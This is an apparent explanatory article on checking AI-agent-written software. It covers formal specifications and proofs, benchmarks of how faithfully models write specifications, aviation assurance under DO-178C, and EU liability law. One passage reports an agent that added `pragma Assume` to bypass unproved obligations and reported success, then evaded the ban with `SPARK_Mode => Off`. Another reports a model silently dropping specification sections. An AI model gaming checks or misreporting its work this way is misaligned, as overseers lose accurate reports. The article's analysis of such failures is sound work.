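| AES (encryption) | Correct results | Published test values |
| X25519 (agreeing on a key) | Correct results | Published test values |
| FrodoKEM (agreeing on a key, even against quantum computers) | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| TLS 1.3 (secure web connections) | No run-time errors | Connecting to OpenSSL |
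| SSH (secure remote login) | No run-time errors | Connecting to OpenSSH |

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. Its encoder packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's encoder put two bits into each number at every size, which is right only for the smallest. It never overflowed or went outside its arrays, so every proof succeeded. It also passed the published tests for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

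Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. However, the paper's table lists only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM, so the specification apparently had no rule about what the encoder should return. That makes the fault a missing specification, like the one for lean-zip's archive reader. A reviewer who only checks the existing rules for mistakes won't find this kind of fault.

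The SSH program had a similar defect. Two computers using SSH each calculate encryption keys by joining several values and hashing them, and the order matters:

- The standard requires HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session).
- The agent wrote HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session).

The opening exchange between the computers doesn't use these keys, so it appeared to work. The first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, which other people had written. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error because both would have calculated the same wrong keys, just as a compressor and decompressor can work together if they share a mistake about a checksum.

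The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations in one module, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After a person noticed, Philipp forbade the trick in the agent's instructions, but the agent later began to exclude pieces of code from proof with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. The project couldn't ban that setting because some code has to be excluded, such as the part that communicates with the network, so a person still has to review each use. This is much like an agent editing a failing test, except that "all obligations proved" sounds more conclusive than "all tests pass".

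Other risks lie outside the proofs. Encryption software can reveal a secret through the time it takes to run, so the project measured timing with separate tools. The compiler that turned the SPARK code into machine code is also unverified.

Philipp estimates that the agents cut supervision time by a factor of 20 to 40. The upper figure comes from FrodoKEM, which took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks (240 working hours) for a junior developer on a similar job. Including the time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agent lowers the factor to about 20. The estimate rests on one comparison with one developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative, but the saving would still matter even if it were much smaller.

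### A bank program whose code nobody read

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a person reviewed the specifications and could also read the code. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, IBM researcher Farchi (2026) deliberately did not read the code. Farchi wrote a specification for bank transfers in ordinary language with some mathematics. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, drafted a proof and generated a Python program that simulated transfers between six accounts.

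The specification's main invariant is that no transfer changes the total of all balances. If S is the total and somebody transfers an amount f, one account loses f and another gains it, so

S′ = S − f + f = S.

If the bank refuses a transfer, nothing changes. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but essentially the same proof still worked, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later. The program also checked that the total was the same before and after each transfer, and it was in every run.

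Farchi then had ChatGPT rewrite the specification in Z, a formal notation. The new version omitted the rule that the paying account must belong to the named payer, so it would have allowed one customer to spend another's money. The proof didn't expose the omission because theft between accounts leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found it by reading the specification and restored the rule.

ChatGPT helped in other ways, proposing correct invariants that Farchi hadn't stated and listing situations to try before relying on the check of the total, including refused transfers and several transfers at once. But when specifications grew beyond a few pages, it sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without saying so, and a person who reads only the specification would have to notice the omissions unaided.

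The conservation proof was also less rigorous than lean-zip's, because Farchi reviewed it by eye and no proof checker was involved. It assumes that the two accounts are different, but the specification doesn't require this. Consider a program that does the following:

```python
def transfer(balances, source, target, amount):
    source_after = balances[source] - amount
    target_after = balances[target] + amount
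    balances[source] = source_after
    balances[target] = target_after
```

One possible bug would let somebody with $100 end up with $130 by transferring $30 from an account to itself. Farchi's program probably doesn't have this bug. If it picked accounts at random as instructed, about one transfer in six would have had the same source and target, and the bug would have made the check of the total fail. But Lean would not have accepted the proof until somebody dealt with this case.

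Farchi acknowledges that the study had no control group and that the same person wrote the specification and judged whether the program was correct. The proof concerns the specification, and nobody proved that the Python code follows it. Conservation of money is also an unusually convenient property, because it is easy to state and applies to every kind of transfer. Rules about who may see an account or approve a payment vary much more.

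### Whether proof only moves the risk

De Moura, who created Lean and so has an obvious interest in proof, makes the strongest case for it. He argues that an agent that tries hard enough can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, while a proof covers every input. He is right on this point, since the table of saved answers that Codex produced in place of a C compiler could never be proved correct for all C programs.

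De Moura goes too far when he writes that "A proof cannot be gamed." An agent can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel, but it can add an assumption, as Philipp's did, or prove something weaker than people wanted. De Moura also sometimes overstates what his own example achieved. In May, the month after the fuzzing study appeared, he wrote in his slides for the talk *Lean* (2026) that the AI "proved the code correct", although the theorem printed below that claim covers only the round trip.

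De Moura also argues that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof fails. The bank study partly supports him. Asking ChatGPT for a proof produced questions about what "amount of money" meant and whether a balance could be negative. But a wrong assumption makes a proof fail only if it conflicts with something people chose to prove. The missing ownership rule, the FrodoKEM encoder and the SSH keys involved no such conflict, so those proofs succeeded.

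The usual objection to proof is that it moves the risk of error from the code to the specification. An agent that misread a shop's refund rule could write the misreading into the specification and prove in seconds that its code follows it.

However, that risk exists without a proof too, since the agent's tests contained the same misreading. A proof removes a separate risk, that the code breaks the rule in some case nobody tested, and leaves people with less to read. Nobody could review every line of a large program as carefully as the three lines of the zlib theorem. But short theorems tend to leave a lot out, as the compressor that changes nothing shows, and fuller ones are harder to read. ImperialViolet's four properties of a table take about ten dense lines of logic.

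De Moura acknowledges that somebody has to decide what "correct" means and that a specification can encode values as well as logic. He suggests that AI can explain formal specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. This would help, but the shop owner would then be approving the explanation, and Lean can't check that the explanation matches the formula, just as it couldn't check SpecGuard's translations. It would be safer to also show the owner what the formula requires in specific cases, such as a second $60 refund on the same order.

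## Agents write the formal specification

Suppose somebody asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the agent also writes the formal specification. With n for the input list and f for the program, the agent might write:

for all positions i < j in f(n), f(n)[i] ≤ f(n)[j].

In English, the output is in order. As with Livshits's sample property for sorting, a program that always returns an empty list complies. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, open with the same example. The specification needs a second condition, which is that the output contains each number as many times as the input does:

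for every number x, count(x, f(n)) = count(x, n).

A proof checker would accept a correct proof with or without the second condition, so somebody has to find the omission by other means.

### Testing the specification itself

Lahiri proposes testing a specification before anyone writes the program. Each test pairs an input with a right output. A specification is "sound" on a set of tests if it accepts every right output. To measure "completeness", a tool alters the right outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

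completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

An unsound specification is over-strict, and one with low completeness is weak.

His main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language for verified programs. It describes a function that returns the elements common to two arrays. In simplified form, with a and b for the arrays and r for the result, it has two conditions:

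```text
for every x:  x in r ==> x in both a and b
for every x:  count(x, r) <= 1
```

The first line requires everything in the result to be in both inputs, and the second forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". To compute both measures on a small case, let a be [1,4,5] and b be [4,5,6], so that [4,5] is a correct result. The specification accepts [4,5], so it is sound on this test. The table lists six altered versions of the result. Its last column shows a corrected specification that replaces the one-way arrow `==>` with `<==>`, so that every shared element must also appear in the result.

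| Altered result | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [4,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [5,4] | Accepts | Accepts |
| Completeness | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 |

With the one-way arrow, a program can again satisfy the specification by returning nothing. In Lahiri's original paper on these measures, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), the altered result [4] revealed this gap, and precise specifications usually scored above 0.66.

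A perfect score isn't always the goal, because [5,4] is a correct output if order doesn't matter. If order does matter, a specification that accepts [5,4] is wrong, and Lahiri's measure can miss the error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), which presents a rival method, gives the example of a function that picks out odd numbers. A specification that let the program shuffle those numbers passed Lahiri's measure, presumably because none of the altered outputs differed only in order.

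The choice of alterations can also change the score completely. The specification with the one-way arrow would score 0 on [] and [4] alone, and 1 on [4,4], [4,6] and [4,5,6] alone. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and models make. Soundness depends just as much on the tests. A specification that required ascending order would pass the single test above but reject [5,4].

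Even so, the measures found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two with copying errors they had missed. A weak specification can also be useful. According to Lahiri, conditions that language models wrote from descriptions of Java functions caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs.

### Specifications that copy the bug

These measures don't need a finished program, but an agent often has one in front of it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a written requirement along with faulty code. Without telling the models about the fault, the researchers asked for a specification to check the code against the requirement, then sorted the results into categories. Four of these apply neatly to the refund rule. Say the written requirement makes clear that the $100 limit covers the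 total refunded on an order, but the code still contains `amount > 100`:

| Specification | Verifier's result on the faulty code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Manager exactly when amount + already_refunded > 100 | Fails | Correct |
| Manager exactly when amount + already_refunded ≥ 100 | Fails | Wrong |
| Manager exactly when amount > 100 | Passes | Misled |
| If amount > 100, then manager | Passes | Weak |

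The "misled" specification repeats the code's mistake, as the agents' tests did in the earlier experiments. The "weak" one states part of the requirement correctly but doesn't cover a second $60 refund. The code could therefore pass because of either fault, and a failure doesn't show that the specification is right.

### Contest problems and competitors' attacks

*Verus-SpecGym* gives the best available figures for how often agents write a faithful specification. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each task, an agent reads the problem and writes two conditions for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. One condition defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct for a valid input.

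Either condition can be weak or over-strict. The researchers illustrate this with a simpler problem than those in the benchmark, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Over-strict about inputs | Requires every number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects [10,20,20,20,30] |
| Weak about inputs | Doesn't require the list to be sorted, so it accepts [3,2,3] |
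| Over-strict about outputs | Never allows −1 |
| Weak about outputs | Accepts any position where the number occurs, not only the first |

A weak condition on inputs can block a proof. Fast search methods need a sorted list, so nobody can prove a program that uses one correct under a specification that also allows unsorted lists.

The researchers needed both right and wrong answers to test the conditions. Codeforces' official tests supplied valid inputs and right outputs. Most of the wrong answers came from "hacks", in which a competitor submits an input designed to break someone else's solution after it has passed the official tests. The specification should reject any hack input that Codeforces rejects as invalid, and any wrong output that a solution gives for a valid one. Real programmers made these mistakes, so they are the natural mistakes that Lahiri asks for.

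On average, a task had 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. The agent saw three of the cases to accept and none of the cases to reject. It had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing, and succeeded only if its specification handled every case correctly.

| Model | Accepted all valid cases | Also rejected all wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
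| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every valid answer also accepted at least one wrong answer. A test suite containing only correct answers would have passed all of these specifications.

The researchers found three common errors: leaving out facts about the input, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. In one task, a specification accepted rectangles that weren't the best available. In another, Gemini wrote such a complicated condition about overlapping intervals that it rejected valid answers, while Claude succeeded with a simpler one. The last three models in the table often failed because their specifications contained syntax errors or wouldn't compile, so their scores reflect unfamiliarity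 with Verus as well as misunderstanding. All six models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

An agent that can solve a problem can't necessarily specify it correctly. The researchers asked GPT-5.3-Codex to solve 187 problems in Python that it had specified incorrectly, and it solved 153. It also judged its own specifications poorly. When shown 191 faulty ones that compiled, it called 49 correct.

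### Why a refund rule is different

A contest problem comes with exact limits on the input, worked examples and a program that checks whether an answer is right, so the agent only has to translate a complete statement. The shop owner's sentence, "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval," has none of these, and no competitors have tried to break it. A shop could build a small set of examples from past disputes with customers, but somebody would still have to decide who was right in each one.

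Lahiri also points out that benchmark functions are self-contained, while real software changes stored data and does several things at once. Suppose two cashiers each refund $60 on the same order at the same moment. Both runs of the function read a previous refund total of $0, so neither requires a manager's approval. The function meets the corrected specification both times, but the shop has paid out $120 without approval. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover the whole refund system.

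Contest problems often have harder logic than the refund rule, which is a single comparison, so an agent might formalise a clear refund rule correctly far more than 78% of the time. But the benchmark can't show how often an agent would misread an unclear rule.

### Translating the specification back into English

Amster and colleagues try to detect unfaithful specifications with claimcheck, a tool that compares them with the written request. One language model describes in English what the formal text guarantees, without seeing the request. A second model compares that description with the request, without seeing the formal text. The steps are separate because a model shown both texts may read the formal text as a description of sorting just because the request says "sort a list", and overlook a missing condition.

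One of their examples is a function that should remove the front element of an array. In simplified form, the Dafny specification says that for an array a with n elements, the result c must be

c = a[0..n − 1].

The general form looks right, but this range drops the last element instead of the first because Dafny counts positions from 0 and excludes the position after the dots. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second reported that this conflicted with the request.

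To test the tool, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a formal text. The 362 pairs in Dafny come from 62 textbook programs. The rest come from problems in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, stated as theorems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Some pairs are intact, and others have one side damaged, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. The researchers also included 1,029 pairs whose formal text somebody had rewritten without changing its meaning. Without these, a judge could score well just by noticing which texts looked edited.

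The table compares claimcheck with a single model that received both texts and the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Errors caught | False alarms on faithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 92.3% | 14% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 94.5% | 8% |
| Lean, single model | 95.9% | about 30% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88.4% | 13% |

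Across the four languages, claimcheck's false-alarm rate ranged from 8% to 22%. In Lean, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost three times as many errors. This is an improvement on the paper's main measure, which averages the false-alarm and miss rates, but a team building a payment system might prefer extra false alarms to missed errors.

Hiding the request from the first model helped. When that model could see the request, the share of errors claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. But the benefit of the two-step method may shrink as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck did about as well as a single call with the same list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, in which translating back into English did worse than direct comparison.

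All 182 damaged Dafny pairs still passed verification, as the benchmark's designers required, so the result doesn't measure how often faulty specifications pass in practice. But each faulty specification had a program that provably met it, so passing is no evidence that a specification is faithful. Amster and colleagues cite Bursuc and others for a rough idea of how common such faults are. Bursuc and others read the specifications in their own benchmark by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated.

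Claimcheck's detection rates may be too optimistic for that kind of fault. Negated theorems, which are easy to spot, make up 92% of the faulty pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and all the texts are short. The tool can also only compare a specification with what somebody wrote down. If an agent formalised the refund rule so that it applied to each refund separately, the first model might write, "A refund of more than $100 requires a manager's approval." That matches the owner's sentence almost word for word, so the second model would have no mismatch to flag.

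### Restatements that a proof checker can confirm

De Moura suggested having AI explain formal specifications in plain language, but Lean can't check that an explanation is accurate. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a partial solution. In his method, called Salt, agents return a program, its specification, a proof, tests and "certificates", which restate the specification in simpler terms. If S is the specification and S′ the certificate, Lean checks a proof that

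S ⇒ S′.

The certificate has to follow from the specification, so someone who reads only the certificate may underestimate what the agent proved but will never overestimate it.

Hickey says that the most familiar kind of certificate is a test turned into a theorem. For the sorting program, it could be "sorting [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3]". This follows from the two conditions at the start of this section, but not from the first alone, because a program that returns an empty list also meets the first. An agent that had left out the second condition couldn't produce this certificate, and the failure would reveal the gap.

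The approach depends on choosing certificates that would expose mistakes. If an agent misread the refund rule, it could truthfully certify that a $101 refund needs a manager, and the owner wouldn't discover the error. It could also certify that a second $60 refund on the same order needs no manager, which the owner would probably reject. Certificates can also leave out unwanted conditions. If the specification required a manager for every refund on a Sunday, a certificate about a Monday refund wouldn't show this. Hickey deals with this partly by questioning the agents, for example by having them justify an assumption or prove a variant of a statement.

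Before any code exists, he also writes down the aim in prose, has the agents look for gaps and contradictions, and answers their questions in a recorded interview. This produces written requirements and acceptance criteria that he fixes in advance. The agents that write proofs may not weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

Hickey used this method to direct a group of agents that, in five weeks, designed a small processor and the software to run on it. The certificates for that system are 1,884 lines of Lean, compared with more than 20,000 lines for its compiler, other software and chip-design tools. But Hickey, who read them, is a specialist in formal methods with decades of experience, and doesn't claim that the method would work for anyone else. A shop owner would still need somebody to translate the certificates out of Lean.

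### What reviewers found in the specifications

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project that also relies on people reading only the specifications. Security engineers use programs called solvers to answer questions such as whether an attacker has any route into a system. If the solver finds a route, anyone can check it, but if it answers that no route exists, there is nothing to check. Philipp's agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built programs that check a solver's written justification for this kind of negative answer.

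A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or proofs. That left about 5,100 of the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust for human review. After review, Philipp froze each specification. An agent that found one unworkable could report the problem with evidence, but was not allowed to edit the specification. Agents in separate sessions also reviewed the specifications by looking for counterexamples.

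The hardest specification defined the meaning of AIR, an intermediate language that Verus uses to prepare questions for a solver. It went through six reviews and failed four. Each time, the agents' own validation program had reported complete success. The reviewers found that the specification allowed false assumptions and confused certain names. In the fourth review, they wrote a file containing a name that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false claim. Philipp kept this file as a permanent test.

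The published standards contained mistakes too. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers, one definition had a misplaced parenthesis. Another, read literally, gave different results from the widely used solver Z3 on 12,867 inputs. An agent that copied the standard exactly would have reproduced both errors. Philipp's specifications follow what the standard's writers evidently meant, and the reviews record each departure from the text.

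Some gaps were deliberate. Under the main theorems, if a checker accepts a justification, the solver's answer is right. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy these theorems, much as an empty list satisfies the sorting specification. Philipp accepts this because a wrong rejection is safer than a wrong approval, and he relies on tests to show that the checkers accept good justifications. For example, two checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from one solver.

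This is good evidence that reviewing specifications finds serious faults, but weaker evidence about human reviewers. Philipp credits the independent reviews, which agents carried out, and doesn't separately count the faults the person found. The agents all came from one family of models, and he cites Knight and Leveson's experiment to warn that such reviewers may make the same mistakes.

### Whether people understand formal specifications

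Research suggests that people are poor at checking formal specifications. In *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023), people judged whether formal specifications of a robot's behaviour were valid. They tended to say yes whether or not it was true, and the researchers report the same bias in earlier experiments with other notations. Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the difficulty, because one version of the task put all the symbols into English. The specifications were also simpler than most real robots would need. The same problem may affect claimcheck and any other tool that expects people to spot a fault once it is in plain language.

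Experts can find formal notation hard too. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at the engineering company Bosch, five of the 11 experts in formal methods leaned towards finding it hard and three towards finding it easy. These are opinions and don't show how many mistakes the experts would make.

Ratings were better in *SpecSyn* (2026), a more recent study in which 17 graduate students reviewed 70 pairs of code and specifications. People had written some of the specifications, and different automated methods had produced the rest. The students rated the specifications from the researchers' own tool about as highly as the human-written ones, both for helping them understand the code and for capturing what it was meant to do. But the students had studied formal verification, and they were rating specifications rather than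 looking for planted errors. Participants in *STL* tended to say yes, so a high rating is weak evidence that a specification is right.

None of these studies tests claimcheck, Salt's certificates or Philipp's review process with non-experts. Amster and colleagues ran no user study, and Hickey reports only his own experience. The participants in TiCoder's study were programmers who judged single examples rather than general rules. Lahiri describes plain-language explanation of formal specifications as largely unexplored. So there is no good evidence yet that a shop owner could reliably approve a formal specification, even with these tools.

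A useful experiment would be to give shop managers a refund policy they know well and several versions of its specification, some faulty, and count the faults they catch with English descriptions, worked cases or both. Until somebody runs it, a team could easily check for automatic approval by mixing a few statements it knows to be false into the list it asks someone to approve. If the reviewer approves those too, the team shouldn't rely on the other approvals.

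## Rules that already assign the job: aviation software and product liability

A company that makes aircraft software must convince a regulator that somebody checked each requirement, whereas a shop owner may approve a specification without reading it. For software whose failure would be most dangerous, someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

Most companies meet the regulations for aviation software by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to meet the regulations, but not the only one. A company that chooses it should meet every objective for its class of software and show the FAA the evidence on request. The European Union Aviation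 Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets the same condition.

### From the aircraft to the code

Under DO-178C, requirements descend to the code in four steps:

1. System engineers decide what each of the aircraft's systems must do, and safety engineers work out what happens if it fails.
2. Software engineers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do.
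3. They break these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from directly.
4. Programmers write the code.

Each item has a link to its parent. Reviewers follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that has no requirement. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not the code, so a test shouldn't just record what a faulty program does, which is what many agents' tests did in the earlier experiments.

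The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. LDRA, which sells testing tools, explains that engineers analyse the hazards before development starts, and that the severity of a failure for the aircraft and its occupants sets the level. Rapita Systems, another vendor, gives the number of objectives at each level. Its count of those that require independence is higher than the more common one, so the table shows both:

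| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Independent (Rapita Systems) | Independent (common count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts differ by three at each level from A to D, perhaps because Rapita Systems included DO-178C's three objectives on dealing with the certification authority.

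On either count, the main difference between the upper levels is who does the checking. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires independence for 25 more. At level A, somebody other than the author must check that the code complies with its low-level requirements and that the test procedures are correct. At level B, the code needs the same independent check, but authors may review their own test procedures. At level C, on the common count, only quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans, must be independent.

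Rapita Systems also lists a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A single test of that length would take about 114,000 years. Since nobody can measure such a low rate before an aircraft enters service, regulators have to rely heavily on evidence about how people produced and checked the software.

### A gap in an altitude-hold requirement

Altitude hold is an autopilot mode that keeps an aircraft at the altitude the pilot selected. Suppose an agent has to write the low-level requirements and code for this high-level requirement:

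"While altitude hold is on, the software shall keep the measured altitude within 100 feet of the selected altitude."

The sentence doesn't cover a failed altitude sensor. The agent fills the gap sensibly enough, by reusing the last good reading:

```python
def altitude_for_hold(reading, valid, last_good):
    if valid:
        return reading
    return last_good
```

In a simplified autopilot, the software corrects the difference between the selected and measured altitudes. If the sensor fails at exactly 10,000 feet, that difference is

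10,000 − 10,000 = 0,

and it remains 0 whatever the aircraft does next. If the aircraft then sinks by 500 feet a minute, after two minutes it will be 1,000 feet too low, and the software will still make no correction. Air traffic controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

DO-178C calls the agent's addition a derived requirement, meaning behaviour that developers add without being able to trace it to a higher requirement, or that goes beyond one. The FAA (2014) covers the handling of derived requirements in its comparison of DO-178C with the previous version. No regulator has published a ruling on an example like this one, but the standard would lead to roughly these steps:

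1. The developers write the behaviour down ("If the altitude reading is invalid, use the last valid reading") and explain why the software needs it.
2. They send it to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. The software team can't settle the matter alone.
3. The safety engineers work out the effect on the aircraft. They would probably reject the agent's choice and require altitude hold to switch off and warn the pilot.
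4. The software team writes new requirements, code and tests that trace to that decision.
5. If the safety engineers find that the failure is hazardous and not merely major, the software moves from level C to level B. That adds seven objectives, and 13 more require independence.

An agent probably wouldn't report that it had filled a gap, but two of the standard's checks could reveal it. Engineers have to test the software with abnormal inputs, and an engineer testing an invalid reading would find that the requirement didn't give an expected result. At levels A to C, engineers also measure which lines of code run during the tests written from requirements. If none of those tests covered a failed sensor, `return last_good` wouldn't run during them, and somebody would have to account for it.

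Both checks depend on where the tests come from. If the agent wrote a test from its own code, that test would run the extra line and pass. The agent could also link the line to the 100-foot requirement, and a reviewer would have to notice that the link was false.

DO-178C also can't correct a bad decision in the top-level requirements. Before two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down based on data from a single faulty sensor. The software broadly did what its requirements specified.

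### When a tool needs its own approval

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a team must qualify a tool that does work people would otherwise do if the team intends to rely on the output without fully checking it by hand. Qualification follows a companion standard, DO-330. According to the software company AdaCore, qualification is meant to provide assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

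The strictness depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. The FAA circular gives these qualification levels, of which 1 is the strictest:

| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses its results to skip other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
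| Miss an error, with no other checks skipped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The FAA hasn't applied this table to coding agents, but the likely results are fairly clear. An agent that writes tests needs no qualification if engineers compare every test with its requirement. If they accept the tests unread, the agent needs qualification level 5, because a bad test can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. If they also skip reviewing level A code because the agent's tests passed, it needs qualification level 4. An agent that writes level A code would need qualification level 1 if nobody checks that code.

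Even level 5 would be difficult. The team would have to specify what the agent should do and show that it does it. They could easily write "Writes a correct test for any requirement in English", but they could never try more than a small share of possible requirements. Frequent updates make this harder. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-checking tool of that name, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. AI companies release new models every few months.

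In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, argues that probabilistic output doesn't fit a qualification process built on predictable tools, and that teams need a human in the loop until the standard changes. This objection is weaker for tests than for some other uses because a team can save an agent's tests and run the same ones every time, though saving them doesn't show that they are good tests.

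For some work, the team could qualify a smaller tool that checks the agent's output instead of qualifying the agent itself. If an agent writes a proof and a qualified proof checker accepts it, nobody needs to trust the agent's reasoning. The FAA already recognises a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. People would still have to review the theorem, for the reasons lean-zip and the bank program showed. No comparable checker exists for tests, because deciding whether a test matches an English requirement is the job the agent took over.

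### What regulators have said about AI-written code

The clearest recent statement is in a discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026), which says that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without that verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing principle to AI, but the paper isn't binding and doesn't specifically mention code or tests.

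Most of EASA's other recent work concerns AI that operates in aviation, such as a system that assists a pilot, rather than AI that writes conventional software. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI but left generative AI for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed further guidance that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, with comments due by 12 August.

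The FAA appears to have published nothing specific about AI-written airborne code. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), a consultancy's post about an aircraft design, says the FAA has no rule or circular for assessing AI-based designs and predicts that the agency will hold them to existing requirements. That would fit how DO-178C treats the output of any unqualified tool.

Standards bodies may soon publish more guidance. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026. It also mentions a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

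Companies are already using these tools. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer who works with Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications at the company. Companies also write a lot of software that never goes into an aircraft, so this example doesn't mean that aircraft are running AI-written code.

### Whether two agents count as independent

No regulator seems to have decided whether one agent can independently check another's work. DO-178C defines independent verification as a check by a person other than the item's developer, and allows a tool to do the equivalent of that person's work. A second agent isn't a person, so it would most naturally count as a tool, and a team that relies on its verdict without checking it must qualify the agent. Two unqualified agents that approve each other's work would therefore not satisfy the standard,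 even if they came from different companies.

The standard doesn't require the author and the checker to make different mistakes. Two engineers who trained together and share an office count as independent. This is a reasonable compromise for people, who at least have separate experience and can lose their jobs for approving careless work. Two sessions of the same model have the same training, and neither faces consequences for approving careless work. If regulators ever accept agents as independent checkers, they should probably ask for evidence about shared errors, which they have never required of people.

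Charrier wants a human in the loop, but EASA warns that this alone is not enough and that the person needs a clear and workable role. Someone who approves hundreds of agent-written tests a day without time to read them would meet the definition of independence but could not judge whether the tests are correct.

### Liability for software in the European Union

Unlike DO-178C, which assigns duties before an aircraft flies, product liability law assigns responsibility after somebody gets hurt and lets companies decide who writes and checks the specification. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this covers software as a service and AI systems.

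The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the new rules nor the 1985 directive they replace. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and people will bring claims under those national laws. The states may not make the protection stricter or looser, apart from a few listed exceptions.

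The manufacturer is liable, meaning whoever develops the product or has somebody else develop it and sells it under their own name. An agent can't be a manufacturer, because only a person or a legal entity can. A company that sells agent-written software is therefore as responsible for it as if its employees had written it. For products from outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A company that substantially modifies another firm's product and then supplies it also counts as the manufacturer, even if an agent made the changes.

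It is less clear whether the company that supplied the agent would also have to pay, and courts will have to settle the question. The maker of a defective component is liable, and if the finished software calls an AI model while it runs, that model could well be a component. If the agent only wrote the code, it looks more like a compiler or a drill, which a manufacturer uses to make a product but doesn't include in it.

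### Why meeting the specification isn't a defence

Suppose a company sells an app that controls home heating. Its specification says, "Turn the heating off when nobody is home." An agent writes the app and its tests, the tests pass, and an engineer proves that the code follows the specification. A family goes away for a week in January, the pipes freeze and burst, and water ruins the kitchen.

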